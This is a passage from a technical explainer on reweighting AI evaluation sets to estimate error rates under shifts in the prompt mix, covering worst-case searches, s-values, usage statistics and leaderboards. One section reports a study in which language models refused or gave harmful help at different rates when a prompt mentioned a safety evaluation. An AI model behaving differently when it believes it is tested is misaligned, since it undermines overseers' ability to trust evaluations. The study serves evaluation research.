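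The I-projection fixes an average and minimises relative entropy. The worst-case problem fixes the relative entropy and maximises an average, so, as Breuer and Csiszár point out, the two are inverses and generally have the same form of solution. The weights are again an exponential tilt, but the feature is now the error itself. Let e_i be 1 if the chatbot got prompt i wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

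w_i = exp(θe_i) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the average of exp(θe_i) over the original set. The positive multiplier θ is the one for which

θ × (weighted error rate) − log Z(θ) = k.

The left side is the relative entropy of the tilted mix, so this mix uses up the whole limit. To see that no other permitted mix is worse, call the original mix P, the tilted one Q and any other one R. Splitting the logarithm as in Dymetman's proof gives

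KL(R||P) = KL(R||Q) + θ × (error rate under R) − log Z(θ).

If R is within the limit, the left side is at most k. Subtracting the equation for k leaves

θ × (error rate under R − error rate under Q) ≤ −KL(R||Q),

and the right side is never positive, so R can't have a higher error rate than Q.

With the named shift's 0.37 nats as the limit, every prompt the chatbot got wrong receives a weight of 6.5 and every other prompt a weight of 0.72. The worst-case error rate is about 32%, compared with 11.25% for the named shift. Here is what happens to the four kinds of prompt:

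| Kind of prompt | Original share | Worst-case share | Original error rate | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 60% | 50% | 2% | 16% |
| Long, English | 20% | 20% | 5% | 32% |
| Short, other language | 15% | 18% | 8% | 44% |
| Long, other language | 5% | 12% | 30% | 79% |

The mix of length and language changes much less than in the named shift. Most of the rise comes from higher error rates within each kind of prompt, with the chatbot failing on short English prompts eight times as often as before. It is hard to imagine a change in users that would single out the failed prompts so exactly, although deployment prompts could be harder in ways that length and language don't capture, like the contracts in an earlier example. Some of the failures may also have been bad luck on one attempt, which no change in the inputs would make more common.

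For right-or-wrong verdicts, the result depends only on the limit and the original error rate. Any system with 49 errors in 1,000 items gets the same 32%, whether its errors are all on one topic or scattered at random. The unrestricted search therefore can't show which of two equally accurate systems is more fragile.

With a worst-case search, nobody has to guess which features will shift. If the limit on relative entropy is large enough to include the real change in the mix, the worst case also covers changes in properties the evaluator never thought of, apart from sampling error. But the limit is hard to choose. Breuer and Csiszár say it has to be set by hand, and that the axioms that favour relative entropy for inferring a distribution have no counterpart for measuring risk. Once the limit reaches −log 0.049, or 3.02 nats, all the weight can go to failed prompts and the worst-case error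 rate is 100%. Breuer and Csiszár also prove that if the loss has no upper bound and a heavy enough tail, the worst case is infinite for any limit above zero.

### Limiting what may move

A simple restriction is to let the weights depend only on length and language. The worst case is then a tilt by the measured error rate of each kind of prompt:

| Limit | Named shift | Worst mix of the four kinds | Worst mix of single prompts |
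|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 6.7% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.17 nats | 8.8% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.37 nats | 11.25% | 12.2% | 31.8% |

As with the first chatbot, the named shift is nearly as bad as any of its size in these two features.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, allow finer restrictions. The user lists variables whose distribution must stay fixed and variables that may change given the fixed ones. The method then looks for the subsample of a chosen size with the highest average loss. Choosing the worst fifth of the data amounts to capping the weights at 5, so the size of the subsample takes the place of the relative-entropy limit. For the chatbot, the results are:

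| What may change | Error rate, worst half | Error rate, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, including which prompts fail | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Length and language | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| Length only, with the language mix fixed | 6.6% | 10.0% |

With four kinds of prompt, finding the worst subsample only requires sorting the kinds by error rate. With many variables, a statistical model has to predict the expected loss for each case. The method fits this model on one part of the data and applies it to another, then uses the observed losses to correct the predictions.

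The researchers tested it on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let the pattern of laboratory testing change. Clinicians at the original hospital ordered a test for 11% of patients, while those at another hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. The worst subsample with a testing rate of 23% contained 39% of the original hospital's patients. The model's estimated accuracy on this subsample was close to its actual accuracy at the other hospital.

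This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the researchers used the other hospital's testing rate to choose the size of the subsample. A worst-case estimate is also only a lower bound on the real accuracy, so a close match means either that the real change was about as harmful as the search allowed or that the match was a coincidence.

The smaller the worst subsamples were, the weaker the link between having sepsis and getting the test. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. This describes a shift that someone could look for, which a worst-case number alone does not.

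Restricting which variables may change doesn't guarantee a plausible worst case. In a simulated example from Thams and colleagues, clinicians test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the subsample contains less than 27% of the patients, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Similarly, when only prompt length may change, the chatbot's worst fifth consists entirely of long prompts.

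Thams and colleagues instead describe the permitted shifts with a few bounded numbers. One number might raise or lower the log-odds of testing for everyone, and another might allow a difference between sick and healthy patients. The user can limit that difference tightly while allowing large changes in the overall testing rate. Choosing the shifts takes knowledge of the setting, and if they leave out an important change, the estimated worst case will be too optimistic.

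### Searches exploit noise

A search for the highest estimated error rate tends to pick a shift whose estimate is too high by chance. Thams and colleagues measured this with a classifier that labels pictures of faces as male or female. Because an image generator produced the faces, they could create new images from any shifted mix and measure the classifier's real accuracy on them.

They let 31 numbers vary, describing how often people with given characteristics were bald, wore lipstick and so on. They then searched for the worst permitted shift in each of 100 validation sets, using either the reweighted accuracy or the second-order approximation described earlier. The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. The averages under the shifts each search chose were:

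| Quantity the search minimised | Estimated accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted accuracy | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| Second-order approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The search using reweighted accuracy reported the larger drop but found the milder shift. Reweighting worked well enough when the approximation had chosen the shift, giving the same average estimate of 86.3%. The bias came from using one noisy estimate both to choose the shift and to measure its effect. An evaluator can reduce it by searching in one half of the evaluation set and estimating the error rate in the other, though this increases sampling noise.

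### How small a shift would break the result?

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for the smallest change that would cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) looks for the most plausible scenario in which a bank breaches its capital limit. When the risk factors follow a normal distribution, this is the breach scenario with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the baseline, which is distance measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. The square of that distance is twice the relative entropy of a shift that moves the factors' average to the scenario and leaves their covariances unchanged.

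The paper's method also lets users exclude scenarios that make no sense, such as those where credit quality improves under stress. Someone evaluating an AI system could add similar constraints, for example that the share of long prompts must not fall.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the reverse approach to statistical findings, such as that a treatment helps. They define the s-value as

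s = exp(−smallest relative entropy at which the finding disappears).

This measure lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. For an average, it equals the smallest value, over all numbers λ, of the average of exp(λZ), where Z is the quantity whose average must reach zero. If the chatbot's makers require an error rate below 10%, Z is 0.9 for a failed prompt and −0.1 for any other. If Z were instead the difference between two systems' errors, the same calculation would give the smallest shift that makes them equally accurate.

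The s-value can also be specific to chosen variables, with everything else keeping its distribution given those variables. For the 10% requirement, the results are:

| What may change | Mix at which the error rate reaches 10% | Relative entropy | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | failed prompts about twice as common | 0.02 nats | 0.98 |
| Length and language | 41% long, 39% non-English | 0.20 nats | 0.82 |
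| Language only | 67% non-English | 0.53 nats | 0.59 |
| Length only | 100% long | 1.39 nats | 0.25 |

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on how much the distribution is likely to shift. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a relative entropy of 0.51 nats. By this rule, the requirement is unstable if length and language can shift together, and falls just below the threshold if only language can shift.

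Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same fitted slope of 0.5 and the same p-value of 0.002, illustrates the difference from ordinary statistical uncertainty. The s-values of the slopes are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The points in the dataset with the highest s-value follow a curve, so changing which part of the curve the data cover is enough to reduce the slope to zero.

With a reverse test, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a limit in advance, but someone still has to judge whether the shift it finds is likely. "67% of prompts in another language" is easier to judge than "0.53 nats", so the mix is worth reporting next to the s-value. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend using variable-specific results to decide what to measure in the new setting. Here the makers should probably find out the language mix before they look into length.

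### A margin around a named shift

Sutter and colleagues combine a named shift with a worst-case search. They first project the data onto the targets. They then look for the highest loss among all mixes Q that still meet the targets and satisfy

KL(projection||Q) ≤ r,

where r is the size of the margin. Unlike the unrestricted search, this can't escape what the evaluator knows about the shift.

In the running example, treat the error rates of the four kinds of prompt as exact. Only the association between length and language can then vary:

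| Margin r | Highest error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25% |
| 0.01 nats | 11.9% |
| 0.05 nats | 12.7% |
| no limit | 16% |

The last figure is the highest value compatible with the marginals, so increasing the margin moves the answer gradually from the projection's estimate to the most pessimistic one.

Sutter and colleagues intended the margin mainly to protect against having too little data. They prove that, with N items, the chance that the true loss exceeds the reported limit shrinks roughly like exp(−rN). The true loss here is the loss under the projection of the full source population, which they take to be the deployment mix. If the deployment mix isn't that projection, the guarantee doesn't apply, however large N is.

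The formula also seems too optimistic for the chatbot. With 1,000 prompts, exp(−rN) is 5% when r is 0.003. If the search may also change the error rates within each kind, this margin gives an upper limit of about 13.7%, which is 1.4 standard errors above the estimate, whereas a 95% upper limit is normally about 1.6 standard errors above. This is probably because the formula counts all 1,000 prompts equally, although 50 of them account for most of the uncertainty. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic and that in practice people usually choose r by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data.

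Their experiments mostly concern training. In one, they trained a heart-disease classifier on 20 patients drawn from the oldest fifth of the men in a dataset of 303 people, and supplied the averages for the whole dataset. For some values of r, the classifier did about as well as one trained on everybody. But the averages included the frequency of heart disease, and an evaluator of a new system may lack such information about outcomes.

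In another experiment, they estimated the cost of one inventory policy from data collected under another. With small margins, their estimates were more accurate and less variable than those from ordinary importance weighting.

### Moving inputs instead of weights

None of these searches can cover inputs that the evaluation set lacks. If a chatbot fails on every prompt above 8,000 tokens but the set's longest prompt has 7,500, the searches will miss those failures.

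The Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, with each share moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Making 1% of prompts 1,000 tokens longer gives a distance of 10 tokens, even if no prompt in the evaluation set was that long. A worst-case search within a maximum Wasserstein distance can therefore consider inputs outside the evaluation set. *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (2018) develops such a search for finance and recovers the relative-entropy worst case as a limit of its solution.

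This suits finance because a bank usually has a pricing function that gives the portfolio's value under any combination of risk factors, including ones that have never occurred. The makers of a chatbot have no such function for errors. If the search moves a prompt from 7,500 tokens to 8,500, someone has to write the longer prompt, run the chatbot on it and grade the answer. They could avoid this by assuming that the error rate changes only slowly with length, but that would be wrong if the chatbot breaks down at 8,000 tokens.

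Transport also requires the evaluator to decide how much each kind of change counts, which is called the transport cost. There is no natural way to weigh adding 1,000 tokens against translating a prompt into Thai, and the worst case depends on the weighting the evaluator picks. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that such searches are computationally hard and often need restrictions on the loss or the transport cost.

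Edited inputs may also be unrealistic. Bachoc and colleagues object to raising one feature while leaving the others unchanged, because this ignores correlations between features and can produce inputs unlike any real ones. For example, a short question padded to 8,500 tokens is a poor substitute for a long contract. Reweighting avoids this problem because it uses only inputs that were collected.

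## Can the method be used for language models and agents?

The calculation is the same for a language model as for any other system. Prompts don't come with a table of features, so the evaluator has to decide which properties matter, label each prompt for them, and find out how common they are in deployment. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser, add another difficulty because their actions affect the inputs they receive next.

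### Features for prompts

A request's length and language are easy to measure. Its topic, its difficulty, the number of earlier turns and the tools it requires may matter just as much, but someone has to define them first.

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations by topic, intent and form, which may be useful features for reweighting. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

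Prompt mixes also differ between groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries to OpenAI models, using MAUVE, a score that is close to 0 when two collections of text are very different. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. MAUVE doesn't identify which features changed, so it can't supply a target for the reweighting.

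Seegmiller and Preum also report that models fine-tuned on one mix of prompts lost 73% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on the mix used for testing. This result measures the benefit of training on the test mix, not how much a fixed model's error rate would rise if the mix changed.

The best features are those that predict errors, and question difficulty is an obvious candidate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) examined Microsoft's phi-4 model on 9,324 benchmark questions. The share of earlier models that had answered a question correctly, a measure of its difficulty, had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's result. The answers of two individual earlier models had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.33.

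*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes keeping a subset of a benchmark, chosen so that its difficulties match a target distribution. This is a coarse form of reweighting because each item gets either full weight or none. Finding the target distribution is harder, because nobody has graded dozens of earlier models on deployment prompts.

### Targets from usage statistics

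Developers have the conversations, but OpenAI points out that privacy usually prevents them from sharing these with outside researchers. Some publish summary statistics instead. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) describes how people used its model Claude in November 2025, including how complex their tasks were, how much autonomy they gave the model, and whether they used it for work, education or personal purposes. Anthropic obtained these figures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts.

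Usage can change quickly. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample from one week in February. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's June report (2026) gave monthly figures, with separate results for conversations and for its API.

An evaluator can use such figures as target marginals, but they describe one company's users. A chatbot for accountants will get a different mix.

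### How labelling errors distort the targets

A classifier that labels prompts will make mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the consequences for Pinterest, which estimates how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Let r be the share of true cases that the classifier recognises, and f the share of other items that it flags by mistake. Then

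measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share).

False alarms matter most for rare features. If the true share is 0.1%, the detection rate r is 90% and the false-alarm rate f is 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one.

Suppose 100 of the second chatbot's 1,000 graded prompts are medical questions, with 30 errors, and the other 900 have 19 errors. In deployment, only 5% of prompts are medical. A classifier with an r of 90% and an f of 10% would report 14%. Here is what the makers would estimate, if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's:

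| Labels in the evaluation set | Target | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, no reweighting | none | 4.9% |
| Correct | correct, 5% | 3.5% |
| Correct | from the classifier, 14% | 6.0% |
| From the classifier | from the classifier, 14% | 4.4% |

If the evaluation set has correct labels but the target comes from the classifier, the estimate moves in the wrong direction. Using the classifier for both moves the estimate only about two fifths of the way to the right answer. Half the flagged prompts in the evaluation set are actually medical, compared with about a third in deployment, and the weights can't correct for this hidden difference.

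If the makers know r and f, they can recover the true share with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this gives (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%. The correction requires an accurate f. If the makers believed f was 9%, they would get 6.2%. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating r and f on items sampled the same way as the traffic, because a classifier may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than others.

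### Safety benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Coverage is a particular problem for safety benchmarks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that developers generally evaluate new models on prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots:

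| Measure of similarity | Among benchmark prompts | Between benchmark prompts and real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Neural sentence embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Kaur cautions that these real queries represent only ordinary use. Deployed systems also face deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks might resemble closely. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

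The averages alone don't show a lack of coverage, because ordinary queries concern so many subjects that most are probably unlike each other too. But a collection of harmful requests contains no recipes or holiday plans, so no weights can make it represent ordinary traffic. The evaluator could use it for the harmful part of the traffic and another set for the rest, then average the two error rates, weighting each by its part's share of the traffic in deployment.

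### Predicting scores on another benchmark

Importance weighting is more likely to work when the two sets of prompts are similar. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used models' results on one set of programming problems to predict their scores on another. The two sets were BigCodeBench (1,140 problems) and a combination of two related benchmarks, HumanEval and EvoEval (992 problems).

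The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers and trained a neural network on each of the two sets to estimate how probable a prompt was in that set. Each prompt's weight was the ratio of the two probabilities, and the largest tenth of the weights were capped.

The tests covered four versions of Code Llama, a family of models from 2023. The average error was 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. Only the smallest model was tested on the share of problems solved on a single attempt, and the errors were 2.2 points in one direction and 2.1 in the other.

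These errors are small, but the two sets may have had similar scores to begin with. Shi and colleagues report no unweighted predictions, but their results for an alternative method, a maximum-entropy model, suggest how large the unweighted errors were. Its average error was 1.7 points, and for each version of Code Llama, the errors in the two directions were equal and opposite. This would happen if the weights were nearly even, so that each prediction was close to the average score on the original set. If so, the main method removed only about a third of the unadjusted error.

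The result also depended on the cap and the sample size. The researchers tried five caps and chose the one described above after seeing the errors. The other four gave average errors between 2.2 and 2.8 points. With only 100 problems in each set, the error reached 17 points for one model.

### Reweighted leaderboards

Leaderboards rank AI systems by their benchmark scores, so a ranking may depend on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Huang (2026) tested this in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. The official score is the share of problems that an agent solves. Huang recalculated the scores of 134 submissions as if each repository had contributed equally, and some scores changed by as much as 12 points.

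Huang then compared every pair among the official top ten, treating differences below 2 points as too small to matter:

| Result | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | one agent is clearly better, and the new mix doesn't materially change that |
| Target-sensitive | 1 | the new mix reverses the result or clearly changes the size of the gap |
| Underpowered | 39 | the gap is below 2 points or its 95% interval includes zero |

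When Huang widened the intervals to account for 45 simultaneous comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. Noise was therefore a bigger obstacle than the choice of mix, though reweighting made the noise worse. One leading agent scored 76.8% after reweighting, with an interval of 69.0% to 83.3%. An ordinary sample of only about 130 problems would give an interval that wide.

Huang also asks how much the mix of tasks would have to change for the leading agent to lose its lead. The sign-flip radius is the smallest total change in the shares that reduces the lead to zero. Increases and decreases both count as positive, so moving one percentage point from one kind of task to another is a change of 0.02. If an agent leads on every kind of task, the radius is infinite.

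Suppose the second chatbot has a rival:

| Kind of prompt | Share | Chatbot's error rate | Rival's error rate | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 60% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Long, English | 20% | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Short, other language | 15% | 8% | 8% | 0 points |
| Long, other language | 5% | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| All | 100% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 0.6 points |

Moving one percentage point of prompts from English to the long non-English group reduces the chatbot's lead by 0.22 points. Moving 2.7 percentage points eliminates the lead, so the sign-flip radius is about 0.055. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value measures the same kind of fragility using relative entropy, and here the smallest shift that eliminates the lead is 0.007 nats. If half the prompts were long and half were non-English, the I-projection would put the rival ahead by 4 points.

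Huang's recalculation fixes the share of every repository, so it is a cell standardisation, or post-stratification, rather than a general I-projection. Equal shares are a reference point, not a forecast of what users will ask for. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes weighting a benchmark's subjects by how often users need them. In its baseline theoretical model, a system's average uncertainty under equal weighting is half what users face, because their tasks tend to come from the large areas that the system knows least well.

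The choice of grader can matter as much as the mix of inputs. Huang also analysed AgentRewardBench, a collection of graded runs by web-browsing agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts graded the runs, but GPT-4o ranked first when the language model GPT-4o-mini graded them. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the agents' success by 7.9 points, and reweighting carries such mistakes into the estimate.

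### When a request looks like a test

Reweighting assumes that a model would respond to a prompt in deployment as it did in the evaluation. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, examined whether this holds when a prompt mentions a test. They took 20 requests and introduced each as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or simply as a standalone request. With two wordings and seven answers for each combination, this gave 840 answers per model. The results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were:

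| Framing | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

OLMo gave harmful help about half as often when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation as when it mentioned a live user. Three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, changed in the opposite direction, refusing 9 to 20 percentage points less often with the evaluation prompt than with the live-user prompt. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

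This was a small pilot study, and a single request produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. Most of the differences between models also faded when Burnat and Davidson used another model to judge the answers, although OLMo still gave less harmful help under the evaluation framing.

If a model behaves differently on prompts that look like tests, weights can't correct for this when every graded prompt looks like a test, because the evaluation set then contains no verdicts on the model's behavior on other prompts. The evaluator needs prompts that look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes getting them by replaying earlier users' conversations through a new model before its release.

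### When a system changes its own inputs

An agent's later inputs depend on its own actions. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file will base its next decision on the wrong text. An evaluator should therefore reweight whole tasks instead of single steps, using features that are known before the agent starts, such as the type of task and the available tools.

Matching a feature of the run itself, such as its length, can give a misleading estimate. Suppose 20% of an agent's evaluation runs take more than 20 steps. Half of these long runs fail, compared with 5% of the others, for an overall failure rate of 14%. In logs from an older, slower agent, 40% of deployment runs took more than 20 steps. Matching that figure would raise the estimate to 23%, even if users bring the same tasks as in the evaluation set and the logged runs were longer only because the older agent was slower.

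Users, too, adapt to a model's responses. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request, and someone who gets a good answer may ask for something harder, so a new model may receive a different mix of prompts from the same users. Repeated attempts also make a user's chance of at least one success higher than the error rate per attempt. If each attempt at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

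In principle, an evaluator can use old runs to estimate how a new agent would perform. Each run's weight is the new agent's probability of taking the recorded actions, divided by the old agent's. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that these weights become unreliable for language models, because small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long text. For many commercial models, these probabilities aren't available.

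Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step. The old agent picks each action half the time, and the new one picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Each step multiplies the run's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 20 steps, the design effect is 2.2. After 100 steps it is about 50, so 1,000 reweighted runs are only about as informative as 20 unweighted ones. Running the new agent on the original tasks avoids this problem, and the evaluator can still reweight the tasks.

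### Grading a random sample of real traffic

Once a system is in use, its makers can grade a random sample of its conversations. This doesn't require constraint features, target marginals or assumptions about the shift, and it shows how the model behaves with real users. In the running example, about 320 randomly chosen deployment prompts would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 reweighted prompts.

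The sample has to be random. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate this with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers sampled responses that users had rejected about twice as often as others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates were biased, and grading more responses didn't help. A company would have the same problem if it graded mainly conversations that users had complained about.

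Unequal sampling is fine if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. Pinterest samples more of the content that its models score as risky, then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that this system has run daily for over a year. Its weights come from the sampling design, so nobody has to estimate how the sample differs from the content it was drawn from.

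Prediction-powered inference can make a random sample go further. It starts with a cheap prediction for every conversation, for example from a language model acting as judge, and uses the graded sample to correct it:

estimate = average prediction over all traffic + average of (verdict − prediction) over the random sample.

If the predictions are systematically too optimistic, the second term removes the bias. Bad predictions can still add noise, so Kawano and colleagues also use a version that scales the predictions according to how well they track the verdicts. They tested it on PRISM with a tenth of the responses graded, estimating average ratings for 63 combinations of model and conversation type:

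| Method | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|
| Graded sample alone | 2.51 |
| + judge's predictions | 2.42 |
| + information about the conversation, such as response length | 2.15 |
| + sharing information across the 63 groups | 1.53 |

The judge's predictions alone helped only slightly. Most of the improvement came from adding information about the conversation and sharing information across groups.

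An old evaluation set can supply the predictions too. The chatbot's makers could predict each deployment prompt's chance of error using the old set's error rate for prompts of similar length and the same language. With 320 graded prompts, this would lower the standard error only from about 1.8 to 1.7 percentage points, because length and language don't predict individual errors well. But if the old error rates were out of date, the random sample would correct the resulting bias, which reweighting alone can't do.

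A company can use a random sample of its current traffic as the evaluation set for questions about a market it hasn't entered. The sample doesn't represent that market directly, so the company reweights the graded sample to match the mix of inputs it assumes the market would have. The reweighting starts from prompts and associations found in real use.

### Checks against real deployment

No published study appears to have reweighted a language model's evaluation set by I-projection and compared the estimated error rate with the model's measured error rate in deployment. The medical studies described earlier tested other kinds of models, and most of their estimates used target statistics split by outcome.

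OpenAI's simulations come closest to applying the method to language models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a test on GPT-5.4 that covered kinds of misbehaviour whose rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying earlier conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. OpenAI also replayed public conversations from WildChat and compared the results with private data from its own service. It describes the predicted failure rates as surprisingly accurate, which suggests that outside researchers can run useful tests on public data.

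These simulations estimate the effect of changing the model while the traffic stays much the same. They support using realistic prompts, but they don't test whether least-change weights predict the effect of a new traffic mix on an unchanged model, which is what reweighting estimates.

A company with live traffic could run that test by measuring the target marginals from unlabelled prompts, recording the reweighted estimate, and then grading a random sample. In the running example, the standard error is 1.8 points for the reweighted estimate and would be about 1.0 for a random sample of 1,000 prompts. A single comparison could therefore detect only errors in the method larger than about 4 points, so the company would need to repeat the test across several shifts.
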